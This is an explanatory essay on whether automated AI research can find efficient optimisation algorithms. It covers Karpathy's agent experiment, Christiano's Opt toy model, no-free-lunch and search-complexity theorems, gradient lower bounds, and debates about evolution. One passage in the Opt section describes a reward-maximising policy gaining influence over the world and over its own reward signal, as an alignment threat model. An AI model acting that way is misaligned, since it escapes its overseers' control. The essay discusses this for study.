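# Can automated AI research be assumed to find efficient optimisation algorithms?

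## What the assumption says and why it matters

Some arguments about the future of artificial intelligence rest on the assumption that automated research will find an efficient optimisation algorithm for any objective people give it. Automated research here means AI systems that propose, implement, run and judge experiments on AI with little human work. An objective is a rule that scores any candidate answer, program or model, and an optimisation algorithm is a procedure for finding candidates that score well. For example, the objective might be to train a language model that predicts unseen text with the lowest error, using a fixed amount of computation. The candidates are then different training methods. If the assumption holds, a laboratory that gives its AI systems this objective and pays for the experiments will get a training method close to the best possible.

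Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, ran a small experiment of this kind in early 2026. He let an AI coding agent edit the training code of a small language model for two days. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training time, and that the same changes gave an 11% speed-up on a larger (but still fairly small) model. The changes improved on Karpathy's starting code, but the assumption is that automated research will get close to the best possible method, and nobody knows how close this result is.

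If the assumption holds, automating AI research is mostly a matter of stating objectives and paying for search. If it fails, AI systems must also supply the insight that human researchers supply now, such as knowing which experiments are worth running and when a good score is meaningless. According to *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), "almost the default story of AI progress" is that once AI research is automatic, each generation of models will be better at building the next, so AI systems superhuman in every domain will arrive shortly afterwards. That story is much easier to believe if stating an objective practically guarantees that search will solve it.

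### Objectives, search and gradient descent

Machine learning is a kind of search, so it takes its vocabulary from search. Cotra's *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* illustrates this with noughts and crosses. Someone who plays the game badly can still produce a strong player by listing every possible strategy, playing them all against each other and keeping the one that wins most. The list of strategies is the search space, the set of candidates that the search can reach. The win rate is the objective. The optimisation algorithm is to try every strategy, which is the crudest method and is called brute force.

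Brute force takes too long for problems much larger than noughts and crosses, so practical methods exploit some structure in the problem. Local search starts from one candidate, tries small changes, keeps a change that helps and repeats. Some objectives need no search. For example, a formula directly gives the a and b that fit a straight line y = ax + b to a set of points with the least squared error.

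Neural networks fall somewhere in between. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large network has billions of them. Testing random changes to billions of weights would take far too long. Gradient descent instead calculates, for every weight at once, how the error would change if that weight increased slightly, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. For example, with a single weight w and an error of (w − 3)², the slope at w = 0 is −6. Moving downhill by one tenth of the slope takes w to 0.6, the next step takes it to 1.08, and each further step gets closer to 3 without trying the values between steps.

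The phrase "optimisation algorithm" has a narrow and a broad sense, which are easily confused. In the narrow sense, it is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes during training. Practitioners call such a rule an optimiser; examples are AdamW, long the standard choice for language models, and the newer Muon. In the broad sense, it is any procedure that finds high-scoring candidates for an objective. This includes whole learning algorithms, which consist of the optimiser, the network design, the choice and order of the data, and every other part of the training method. The assumption concerns the broad sense, so an agent that discovers a better optimiser has improved only one part of one procedure, for one family of objectives.

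(Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, use "optimiser" differently again. Evan Hubinger, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), defined an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible plans or policies according to some objective. On that definition the trained model itself may be one.)

Automated research on training methods is a search that contains another search. The inner search uses gradient descent to look for good weights, and the outer search looks for a good way to run the inner one. Evaluating the opening objective for a single candidate takes a complete training run, which may last minutes for a toy model and months for a leading one. Much of the difficulty discussed later comes from needing a full run for every evaluation.

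### Four claims in one

Someone who accepts the assumption accepts four separate things.

1. *Existence*: an efficient algorithm for the objective exists.
2. *Discovery*: automated search can find that algorithm at an affordable cost.
3. *Transfer*: the algorithm still works at the scale where people need it.
4. *Sufficiency*: finding the algorithm completes most of the research.

An efficient algorithm may not exist even when the objective is clear. A combination lock gives a score of one for the right code and zero for every other. Near misses give no hint, so the only method is to try codes, and each extra digit multiplies the work by ten. Fitting a straight line is at the other extreme and can be done efficiently. Training AI models is presumably in between, since good methods already exist, but their existence doesn't show how much better the best possible method is.

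An algorithm can exist without a search being able to find it in practice. Cotra makes this point about neural networks. A theorem guarantees that some sufficiently large network can represent virtually any function, but gradient descent may be astronomically unlikely to find the right weights. She thinks it plausible that it will find them for the models she has in mind. The outer search for an algorithm faces the same problem, and each of its evaluations takes more compute. Assuming discovery therefore means assuming both that the algorithm exists and that the search can find it within a feasible number of training runs.

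Because full-scale runs are expensive, researchers test ideas on proxy tasks, which are small, cheap experiments that stand in for the large one. Karpathy expected the large laboratories to have swarms of agents tune small models and to promote the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones. His own training code was 630 lines, and Kahn notes that the code behind a leading model is orders of magnitude bigger. Karpathy granted that it is "a lot more complex at scale" but called the remaining work "just engineering". He is right if changes that help small models mostly transfer to large ones, but if many of them work only because the model is small, the agents will have optimised the wrong thing.

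Sufficiency is a claim about research rather than algorithms. Even if a laboratory could get a near-perfect method for optimising any objective it wrote down, somebody would still have to decide which objectives are worth writing down, notice when the score has stopped tracking what people wanted, and work out what unexpected results mean. Whether search can do most of AI research therefore depends on how much of a good researcher's effort goes into these tasks.

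The four claims build on one another, so moderate confidence in each leaves rather little confidence in all of them together. For illustration, a reader who assigns 80% probability to existence, and 80% to each later claim if the earlier ones hold, ends up with 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The claims can also be true to different degrees, and will hold better for some objectives than for others, whereas the assumption as stated covers any objective.

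### Christiano's magic box

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has given the cleanest picture of a world in which optimisation is no longer an obstacle. Christiano (2019), in *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, imagines a magic box, Opt. Its input is a program U that takes any string of n bits (zeros and ones) and returns a number. Its output is the string with the highest number:

Opt(U) = argmax U(x), over all x in {0, 1}ⁿ

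Opt is remarkable because it needs only n times as much computation as a single evaluation of U. Brute force needs 2ⁿ evaluations, one for each string of n bits. Each extra bit therefore doubles the work of brute force, but adds the equivalent of only one evaluation to Opt's. For n = 100, Opt needs the equivalent of 100 evaluations and brute force needs 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion evaluations a second, brute force would take some 40 trillion years.

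The box has many uses because a string of bits can encode anything, including computer programs. Christiano describes how to build a powerful AI system with two calls to the box.

The first call produces a world model. The builder collects data from many sensors, including a "reward channel" that carries the signal the system is supposed to maximise. U treats its input as a program M and scores M by how well it predicts the recorded data. Opt returns the best predictor of that length.

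The second call to Opt produces a policy, a program that chooses actions. This time U takes a policy π as input, runs it in the world model M from the first call, and outputs the reward π collects. Opt returns the policy that collects the most. The resulting system can predict and plan, though nobody had to understand prediction or planning to build it.

Nobody has made it safe either. A policy that is very good at raising the reward signal may gain influence over the world, and over the signal itself, to keep the signal high. Christiano asked whether someone with the same box could build an AI that gains influence just as effectively but uses it on people's behalf and stays responsive to their instructions, with little overhead. He hoped the proportional overhead would shrink towards zero as models grew more complex, but he would accept a constant factor at worst.

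The model isolates the alignment problem by assuming that optimisation is solved. Christiano lists "We don't have to worry about optimization difficulty" among the ways in which Opt is easier to study than real machine learning. He did not predict that anyone would build such a box. When the commenter Wei Dai objected that finding the maximum takes 2ⁿ evaluations in the worst case, so the box cannot exist as described, Christiano agreed (the next section covers the proofs about what search can guarantee). Dai also brought up ciphers, a realistic counterpart to the combination lock. Cryptographers generally cannot prove that there is no fast way to break a cipher, so they rely on the fact that many clever people have looked for one and failed. Christiano comes closest to a claim about real systems when he remarks that the box's capability is "vaguely similar" to modern machine learning.

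Even so, the toy model is useful for thinking about automated research, because it shows how much difficulty remains even when optimisation is extremely efficient. Let U be the opening objective, so that one evaluation is one training run. Karpathy's 630 lines of code, at a guess of 30 characters a line and eight bits a character, make a string of about 150,000 bits. To return the best program of that length, Opt would need the equivalent of 150,000 training runs, while brute force would need a number of runs with some 45,000 digits. Karpathy's agent used only 700 runs because it started from a working program and looked for improvements, with no guarantee of finding the best program. Somebody could conceivably do 150,000 runs for a small model. That many runs would be out of the question for a leading model, so a laboratory that had Opt would still have to use proxy tasks.

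The commenter Buck pointed out that Opt can find an input on which a given policy behaves badly, but cannot directly find a policy whose worst behaviour is good. To score a policy by its worst behaviour, U would have to search over all inputs, which would mean calling Opt inside U, and the rules do not allow that. Opt is an oracle for NP, roughly the class of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly, so it does not make it easy to optimise objectives that take a lot of computation to score.

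Of the four claims, assuming Opt establishes existence and discovery for every U. It removes the need for transfer only when Opt's owner can run U at full scale. It doesn't help with sufficiency, because Christiano's whole problem is which U to write, and he thought that problem might be unsolvable even with Opt.

### A premise in safety work, a forecast elsewhere

Alignment researchers have long assumed powerful optimisation for the sake of argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has chosen its research problems by asking what would remain unsolved if the challenge were far simpler, for instance if researchers had plenty of computing power and very simple goals. *Unbounded analysis*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, justifies this approach by arguing that someone who cannot solve a problem with unlimited computing power certainly cannot solve it with a real computer,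 and is probably confused about what the problem is.

The main example in *Unbounded analysis* also shows why nobody should read such a premise as a prediction. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfect chess by searching the tree of all legal moves, which is finite because of the rule that ends drawn-out games. The objective and a procedure that would meet it in principle were both clear from the start. But it took another 47 years for the computer Deep Blue to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and in that time people came up with several basic insights, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move.

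The two uses differ in the consequences of being wrong. A safety researcher who assumes that an AI system will optimise very well, and designs for that case, has mostly wasted some effort if the system turns out weaker. A forecaster who wrongly assumes the same thing gets the date of automated research wrong, perhaps by a lot, along with any policy that depends on it.

Although the assumption is cautious about the threat, it can be too generous to safety schemes. Christiano counts it as an advantage of his setting that the builder can use Opt to search for any input on which a policy misbehaves. A safety scheme that works this way depends on Opt as much as the threat does. If the available search is weaker than Opt, it may miss a rare bad input, and the scheme would then fail.

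### Where the assumption turns up

The assumption has no single author, and hardly anyone defends it in the bare form given at the start. It appears as a step in arguments about something else. In an earlier online discussion, Christiano gave the example of a research programme that might yield powerful AI by searching for better classes of model and improved optimisation algorithms, and running the results on larger and larger hardware. He wanted a general recipe for turning the products of such a programme into a safe and still competitive AI system, with extra effort that grows more slowly than the effort put into the programme itself. He treated the improved algorithms as an input and did not need to consider how hard they are to find.

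Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, comes closer to a forecast. He observes that the tasks that can be automated include those that make up AI research and development, and concludes that current trends could lead to AI technology that improves itself recursively through many specialised systems rather than a single self-modifying agent. He also states, in a section heading, that optimising an AI system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. If so, AI development consists of tasks of the same general kind as those AI already does. For the argument to work, such tasks must be sufficient for AI research, with little else needed.

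The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues from the history of deep learning that "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized". Its "verifier's law" predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Ease of verification depends on five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it can rank solutions rather than just pass or fail them. The essay predicts that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties.

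This is the most careful of the near-statements, and its conditions narrow it considerably. "Possible to solve" assumes that a solution exists. A full-scale training run cannot be evaluated in seconds, so the opening example fails the speed condition unless researchers substitute a small proxy. The result then depends on how closely the proxy tracks real quality, which is the transfer claim again. The law may well be true of the problems it covers and still have little bearing on training methods at the scale that matters most.

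Karpathy was less guarded, writing that "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a proxy that takes less compute, such as training a smaller network, "can be autoresearched by an agent swarm". This claim is nearly as broad as the assumption, although to "autoresearch" a metric could mean only to improve it somewhat. Critics replied that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, an older family of methods that automate the choice of data, network design and settings. Karpathy answered that the older search over network designs was useless by comparison, because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. Their dispute is about discovery, and in particular whether language models still need people to define the search space in advance.

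Reed disputes a different step. He is willing to suppose that AI systems will automate AI research, but denies that superintelligence in every domain would quickly follow, because a data centre cut off from the economy has no good targets to optimise. He argues that most valuable tasks have no record of people doing them, and that only customers, voters or opponents can show whether the work succeeded. He thinks the same problem affects AI research itself. Automated researchers looking for a better algorithm for continual learning (learning on the job, after training has ended) could not tell which of two candidates was better without a realistic set of problems to try them on. Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess. It has little force against the opening example, where the text to predict is already on disk and the error is a single number, but a good deal more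 against objectives that nobody yet knows how to score.

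## What theory and the example of evolution can show

The assumption is false if it is meant to cover every possible objective. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this in the 1990s, first in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search* and then in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They showed that every search method, including random guessing, performs equally well when averaged over all possible objectives, so a method that does better than others on one class of objectives does worse on another.

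For example, suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1, which makes eight possible objectives. A method that tests A and then B finds a candidate scoring 1 under six of the eight. A method that tests C first and uses the result to choose between A and B also succeeds under six. C's score doesn't help with that choice because, whatever it is, A scores 1 under half of the objectives that remain possible, and so does B.

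In general, for any two search methods a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summing over all objectives f

where m is the number of candidates tested and d is the list of scores that the tests return. The theorem needs two conditions, which the website *No Free Lunch Theorems* gives: the set of candidates is finite, and the method never tests the same one twice. A search over programs of limited length can meet both.

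So a search is efficient only when it suits the structure of its problem. Wolpert and Macready wrote in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that doing better than random requires knowledge of the specific problem. An automated researcher needs this knowledge too, and it can come from the people who define the search space, the text the researcher has learned from, or its own earlier experiments.

The theorem is much weaker than it sounds because almost all of the objectives it averages over are noise. For programs of 100 bits that score 0 or 1, there are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ possible objectives, and in nearly all of them a program's score is unrelated to the scores of similar programs. Real objectives are far more regular. Two training scripts that differ in one setting usually end up with similar errors, so it makes sense to look for a better script among those similar to a good one.

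The no free lunch theorem also applies to people. Averaged over all objectives, human researchers do no better than random guessing, yet they have found good training methods. The regularities they exploit are also available to machines. The theorem therefore shows that the assumption cannot hold for "any objective", but it is not evidence that machines will do worse than people on the objectives anyone cares about.

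### Universal search

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a single search method that is optimal, up to a constant factor, for every problem whose answers a program can check. The method runs all possible programs in parallel and gives a program of l bits a share 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, so short programs get most of it. Whenever a program produces an answer, the method checks it. If some program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, Levin's search solves it in roughly 2ˡ × t steps. Theorists call the factor 2ˡ a constant because it does not grow with the size of the problem.

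If a program of 100 bits, or about twelve characters of code, solves the problem in one second, Levin's search may need 2¹⁰⁰ seconds. That is 4 × 10²² years, about three trillion times the age of the universe. Karpathy's small training script was about 150,000 bits by the earlier guess.

Marcus Hutter got rid of the multiplying factor in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. He starts from a program p* that solves the problem correctly but perhaps very slowly. His method then searches through proofs instead of programs. It looks for a proof that some other program p always gives the same answers as p* and finishes within a time t_p, and it concentrates its effort on the program with the best proven time so far. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) writes out the running time on an input x:

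5 · t_p(x) + d · (time needed to compute t_p(x)) + c

The constants d and c depend on the program p but not on x. So on large enough inputs, Hutter's method takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program whose correctness and speed anyone could prove, provided the time bound is quick to compute.

The exponential search time has moved into the constants. Searching through proofs takes exponential time, just as searching through programs does, because each extra bit of proof doubles the number of proofs to try. Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ "do not even make sense within this universe", and that one may view both searches as academic exercises.

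Hutter's method requires a proof, which makes it even less useful for AI research. A laboratory could define the best training script as the output of a program that tries every script up to some length and returns the one with the lowest error. Hutter's method would help only if a much faster program could be proved to return the same script. Researchers choose training methods by experiment and have no proofs of this kind.

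Hutter also cites a theorem by Manuel Blum, under which some problems have no fastest algorithm. For these problems there is a sequence of ever longer and faster programs, and no program can compute the sequence. The known examples are artificial, but they show that a well-defined problem need not have a best possible method.

Levin's search is a very clear example of an algorithm that exists but is of no practical use. The difficulty lies in guessing which programs are likely to work. Levin's search divides its time on the assumption that shorter programs are more likely to work, so it does well on problems with short solutions and badly on the rest, which is consistent with no free lunch. A search with better guesses would spend its time on more promising programs and could finish enormously sooner.

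### Hardness in the worst case

A general method that avoided the exponential factor would amount to Christiano's magic box, Opt, which finds the best string of n bits with only as much computation as n evaluations take. If the string encoded a school timetable and the score were minus the number of clashes, Opt would return a timetable without clashes whenever one exists. Timetabling is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP. Thousands of other problems have the same property. Computer scientists have looked for an efficient method for over fifty years, and most believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

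Even Opt could not directly find a policy whose worst behaviour is good, and some research objectives are hard in the same way. The discussion under Christiano's post gives ciphers as an example. Opt could find a flaw in a cipher, as individual researchers sometimes do. Designing a fast cipher with no flaws is a harder kind of problem, which cryptographers tackle through field-wide contests. Showing that no cipher above a certain speed can be secure is equally hard in a different way, and cryptographers leave such questions unsolved.

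Training a neural network is hard in this sense. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (1992), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest considered a network of three units, two that read the inputs and a third that combines their outputs. They proved that deciding whether any setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly is NP-complete. Unless every NP-complete problem can be solved quickly, no training algorithm can be both fast and guaranteed to find the best weights, even for a network that small.

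Engineers nevertheless train networks with billions of weights every day. Blum and Rivest's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the worst possible set of examples and finding a perfect fit where one exists. Real data are easier to fit than the worst case, a nearly perfect fit is usually good enough, and a network with many more weights than it needs tends to be easier to train than a minimal one. Anyone who had taken the theorem as a reason to expect deep learning to fail would have been wrong. The same caution applies to the outer search for training methods. Its worst case is certainly hopeless, but that is weak evidence about how hard the cases people meet will be, except where somebody has made them hard on purpose, as cryptographers do.

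### Limits on gradient methods

Theorists have proved much sharper results about the optimiser in the narrow sense, the rule that updates the weights. They study first-order methods, which use only the value and gradient of an objective at chosen points. Gradient descent, AdamW and Muon are all first-order methods.

The simplest setting is a smooth convex function, roughly a bowl whose slope never changes abruptly. Let L be the fastest rate at which the slope can change and R the distance from the starting point to the bottom. In the worst case the error of any first-order method after k steps is at least

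3LR² / 32(k + 1)²

as long as the function has more than 2k dimensions. The proof uses a function that gives away information slowly. It links the coordinates in a chain, so the gradient at the starting point involves only the first coordinate, and each later gradient brings in at most one more. After k steps the method knows nothing about the coordinates further along the chain, and the error cannot be smaller than their contribution.

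After k steps, ordinary gradient descent guarantees an error proportional to 1/k. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov published a method that adds a carefully chosen amount of momentum to each step and guarantees an error proportional to 1/k², which matches the lower bound apart from a constant. To cut the error to a millionth, gradient descent may need on the order of a million steps and Nesterov's method on the order of a thousand. No automated researcher will find a first-order method that improves on the 1/k² rate for this whole class of functions.

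Neural networks are outside this class. Their error surfaces have many valleys, and training estimates each gradient from a small random batch of data, so the gradient is noisy. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) covers functions that are smooth but need not be convex, with noisy gradients that are right on average. The goal is to find a point where the surface is nearly flat, with a gradient of size at most ε, which is easier than finding the lowest point. In the worst case, any first-order method needs at least on the order of ε⁻⁴ noisy gradients to do this, so halving ε multiplies the work by sixteen. Stochastic gradient descent, which simply steps downhill along each noisy gradient, achieves this rate and is therefore already optimal in this setting.

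The bound falls when the functions have more structure. Arjevani and colleagues proved a lower bound of ε⁻³ for noisy gradients that vary smoothly from point to point (on average, in the squared sense), and methods that reuse earlier gradients to cancel some of the noise achieve it. Convexity makes a bigger difference. According to *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points with Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019), plain stochastic gradient descent still needs ε⁻⁴ steps on some convex functions with ordinary Gaussian noise, whereas more complicated methods need only about ε⁻².

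| Setting | Order of noisy gradients needed | For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, possibly non-convex | ε⁻⁴ | 100,000,000 |
| The same, with smoothly varying noisy gradients | ε⁻³ | 1,000,000 |
| Convex, best known methods | about ε⁻² | 10,000 |

In the first of these settings, an automated researcher could at most improve a constant, because people already have the efficient algorithm. Further gains have to come from properties that real networks have and the worst-case functions lack. The convex row is encouraging because it shows that knowing one extra fact about the function can save a factor of ten thousand. But plain stochastic gradient descent doesn't exploit that fact. People had to develop other methods that do, which *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points with Stochastic Gradient Descent* describes as more complicated and less natural.

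Practice shows that real networks have some useful properties, though nobody knows a full list of them. If the worst case were typical, plain stochastic gradient descent would be hard to beat, yet engineers have long trained language models with AdamW, which adapts the step size separately for each weight. Theorists are still trying to describe what such methods can and cannot do. *Complexity Lower Bounds of Adaptive Gradient Algorithms for Non-convex Stochastic Optimization* (2025) covers these methods under a looser smoothness condition than usual.

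These bounds also don't constrain most AI research. They count the gradients needed to descend a given surface. A researcher who changes the network design or the training data changes the surface, and lower bounds for the old surface don't apply to the new one. Reaching a flat point doesn't guarantee a good model either. The theorems rule out an extremely fast all-purpose optimiser, but they don't establish how much better a whole training method could get.

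### Evolution as an existence proof

Theory can settle little about real problems, so people look for an example, and the obvious one is the human brain. Natural selection keeps only the variants that reproduce. It works without foresight or a theory of learning, yet it produced an algorithm that can learn calculus. People argue that if a blind search could do this, a search that engineers direct at intelligence should also succeed.

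Brains show that an efficient learning algorithm for a very wide range of tasks exists, and that it can run on about 20 watts. They are weaker evidence that such an algorithm is easy to find, because of a selection effect that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Creatures who ask whether evolution can produce intelligence must live on a planet where it did. Even if this happened on only one suitable planet in a billion, everyone who asked would see that evolution had succeeded on their own planet, just as they would if it succeeded on every planet. Human existence alone is therefore poor evidence that the search was easy.

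Shulman and Bostrom thought evolution was still informative despite this objection. Observers must have ancestors that became intelligent, but they could exist without clever crows or octopuses. Sophisticated learning and problem solving evolved separately in several distant lineages, which suggests that at least those steps were not extremely improbable. The objection still applies to the later steps that only human ancestors took, and its strength depends on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

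Evolution also used a great deal of computation. In her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra took the computation in the nervous systems of all animals alive at a typical moment and added it up over roughly a billion years, which gave an estimate of about 10⁴¹ operations. A data centre with a million chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need three trillion years to perform that many. The estimate covers one successful run, so if only one planet in a million succeeds, the expected computation per success is a million times greater.

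The estimate could also be far higher than what engineers would need. Evolution selected for reproduction, and for most of its history intelligence contributed little to that, if anything. A search that rewards intelligence directly, starts from known learning algorithms and skips the long evolution of simple animals might need many orders of magnitude less computation. The size of that saving is a guess, so evolution gives only a very loose upper bound on the computation needed for discovery.

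Laboratories also divide their computation differently from evolution. Quintin Pope points out, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, that the best way known to turn a fixed amount of computation into capability is to train one big model. Spreading the computation over millions of tiny models with slightly different designs gives much worse results. Laboratories do use small models to tune the training process first, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. But most of their computation goes into the inner search, for weights, while evolution is an example of what an outer search can do with an astronomical number of tries.

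### Clune's case for AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune nevertheless thinks that AI researchers should imitate evolution, using a feasible amount of computation. In *AI-GAs* (2019), he contrasts two routes to AI as capable as people. On the manual route, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then assemble them. On the other, they write an AI-generating algorithm, which starts from simple ingredients and learns everything else, including how to learn.

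He argues against the manual route because both of its phases look daunting. He lists dozens of building blocks that the field had already proposed, among them convolution, attention, external memory and many kinds of exploration, and asks how many more are missing and how long it will take to find the right version of each. The second phase is to combine them. One version of a block may work with some other blocks and fail with the rest, and a machine made of hundreds of interacting black boxes would be extremely hard to debug. The most ambitious combinations he knew of used roughly six to thirteen blocks. He also sees a sociological difficulty, because science rewards small teams for publishing a few papers a year, while assembling everything might take something like the Apollo programme.

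Clune supports the case for automation with the history of machine learning, in which learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-made ones. Researchers first tried to program computer vision by hand. They then designed visual features by hand and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they let networks learn the features as well, and the results were much better. Clune expected learned solutions to replace hand-designed learning methods too. By 2019 automated searches over network designs had produced the best published results on CIFAR and ImageNet, two standard image benchmarks.

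Clune divides the programme into three pillars: learning the network design, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the environments in which a system learns. The first two are searches of the kind the assumption describes. The third requires inventing suitable challenges, which comes close to inventing objectives, and Clune considers it the hardest and least studied. So even the leading advocate of automated discovery expected the main difficulty to lie outside optimising a given objective, which counts against the sufficiency claim.

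Clune thought it more likely than not that AI-generating algorithms would produce general AI before the manual approach did, but he called the two routes roughly equally promising and wanted researchers to pursue both. He also conceded that evolution took "unfathomable amounts of computation", and wrote that it was an open scientific question how to keep whatever made evolution work without most of that computation. His argument from history relies on cases like computer vision, where systems improved when learned features replaced hand-made ones. But people designed the learning algorithms, so the trend shows only that learning features works better than designing them by hand. Clune extrapolates from that to the learning algorithms themselves.

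### Byrnes on how little an outer search can supply

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued against that extrapolation in 2021 in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can.) He doesn't argue against automated research as a whole, only against a future in which an automated outer search does most of the design work, the resulting inner algorithm is intelligent without further help from the outer one, and the programmers have no idea how it works. He accepts using an outer search to tune the settings of an algorithm that people designed, and expects this to be part of the path to AGI.

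He prefers instead to compare the human genome to a learning system's source code, a lifetime of learning to training, and evolution to the engineers who write the code.

Byrnes argues that learning algorithms can be good at recognising pictures but poor at inventing learning algorithms, because automated design suits algorithms that need little compute to run and are extremely complicated. An image classifier can run thousands of times a second, so a search can test it millions of times, and it has to contain more detail about the shapes and colours of trucks than anyone could write down. One run of a learning algorithm, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and the principles behind it are few and general, such as following the gradient or expecting things seen before to turn up again. People can think of those principles themselves, and Byrnes wrote that, as of 2021, people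 had devised every known learning algorithm.

The time each run takes limits how much an outer search can learn. Byrnes considers a search that lets a candidate algorithm learn about the world from scratch, scores the result, edits the algorithm and starts again. He guesses that each run would take weeks or months at least, and quite possibly more than a year. In the time people are willing to wait, such a search gets perhaps dozens of bits of information from its results. He contrasts this with the training of AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system, which used many gigabytes of experience to shape its weights. Dozens of bits are enough to adjust a few settings of an algorithm that people designed, but not to specify a new one.

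A yes-or-no verdict on an experiment carries at most one bit of information. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments, and knowing which 20 helped amounts to about 130 bits. The numerical scores and training logs would have carried more, but 130 bits is tiny compared with the roughly 150,000 bits in the script. Nearly all of the design existed before the search began or came from the model that proposed the changes.

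Finally, Byrnes expects an algorithm that a search finds inside a black box to run slower than a human design of the same thing, possibly by orders of magnitude. A large neural network can in principle represent any algorithm, but it carries out every one of them by multiplying matrices. A network that has learned to sort a list, for example, will do it much more slowly than ordinary sorting code on the same chip. Programmers who know that their system needs to sort can write the fast version directly.

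### The answers he received

Commenters on the post disputed nearly every step of its argument. One called it close to a straw man because it left out Clune's programme and experiments in which searches evolve optimisers and whole learning algorithms, such as AutoML-Zero. The strongest example was a 2021 paper by John Co-Reyes and colleagues, who used an evolutionary search to look for reinforcement learning loss functions, the formulas that a system minimises as it learns from rewards. One search found temporal-difference learning, a classic method that corrects each prediction of future reward using the prediction made a moment later. The commenter asked why this didn't count as a search inventing a learning algorithm.

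Byrnes replied that the loss function was a small tree of operations from a space of fewer than 2¹⁰⁴ possibilities, so he calculated that the search supplied at most 104 bits of information. To run the resulting system, he would first have to write what he guessed were many thousands of lines of ordinary code. That code would implement methods people had worked out for exploring, storing experience and minimising the loss by gradient descent. The researchers had deliberately made their search language expressive enough to include existing algorithms, so he was not surprised that the search could find one.

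This reply is convincing about who did most of the designing, but the number of bits is a poor measure of a discovery's importance. Temporal-difference learning can be written in 104 bits of a suitable language, and it is one of the central ideas in its field. Byrnes himself holds that learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles, and a small number of bits can specify simple principles once somebody has supplied the right vocabulary. He partly concedes this in the same exchange, writing that AGI might be only a few more outer-loop searches away, though he doubts it. His count shows that people supplied the vocabulary, but it doesn't show whether a search could find something new and important in a good one.

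The same critic appealed to the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that exploit more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Byrnes takes the lesson to mean that programmers should let a learning algorithm discover facts about the world, such as the value of a queen in chess, instead of writing them into programs. He points out that every success on Sutton's list is a learning algorithm that people wrote. People also invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017, and he doubts that many researchers consider it a step in the wrong direction.

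Another commenter thought that Byrnes's claim was true only by definition. GPT-3 could read a thousand-word article and then answer questions about it, which looks like learning, and gradient descent had produced that ability without anyone designing it. The commenter suggested that, to exclude such cases, Byrnes must mean by "learning algorithm" only an algorithm that people understand, and people would of course have designed all of those. Byrnes answered that GPT-3 could combine ideas it already had but could not keep building new ideas on one another indefinitely without changing its weights. Others replied that a system could keep new knowledge in an external memory. They did not settle the point, which matters here because it determines whether the inner search already invents learning algorithms as a by-product. If it does, Byrnes's claim that people had invented all of them was out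 of date when he made it.

The commenter who raised GPT-3 accepted that weak progress in automated search for learning algorithms was some evidence against the fully automated route. The commenter's rough estimate was perhaps 10³³ operations with foreseeable methods, up from the 10²⁸ he or she might have given earlier. The million-chip data centre from the evolution example would take about four months to perform 10²⁸ operations and about 30,000 years to perform 10³³. The commenter called this change of mind "pretty modest", but it turns a feasible search into an impractical one, at least until chips or methods improve a great deal. Both figures are still many orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate for evolution.

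The commenter expected that running learned algorithms inside a network would slow them down by well under a factor of ten, because engineers can choose a network design that suits their chips and let training find algorithms that work well within it. Byrnes maintained that the slowdown would be "orders of magnitude", and gave the example of an older type of network having to learn tree search, which its operations are badly suited to. Neither had measurements. Byrnes agreed that somebody could investigate how inefficiently a given network runs a given algorithm.

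### What changes when a language model makes the proposals

Byrnes was writing about searches that mutate their candidates blindly, or nearly so. Much of his argument does not apply to the agents now doing AI research, which are language models that write code. A model that proposes a new training method writes it as an ordinary program, which people can read and which runs as fast as any other program, so the objection about speed no longer holds. Experiments also don't have to supply every bit of the design, because the model was trained on a large share of what people have written about machine learning. A single proposal can contain thousands of bits of sensible design before anyone has tested it.

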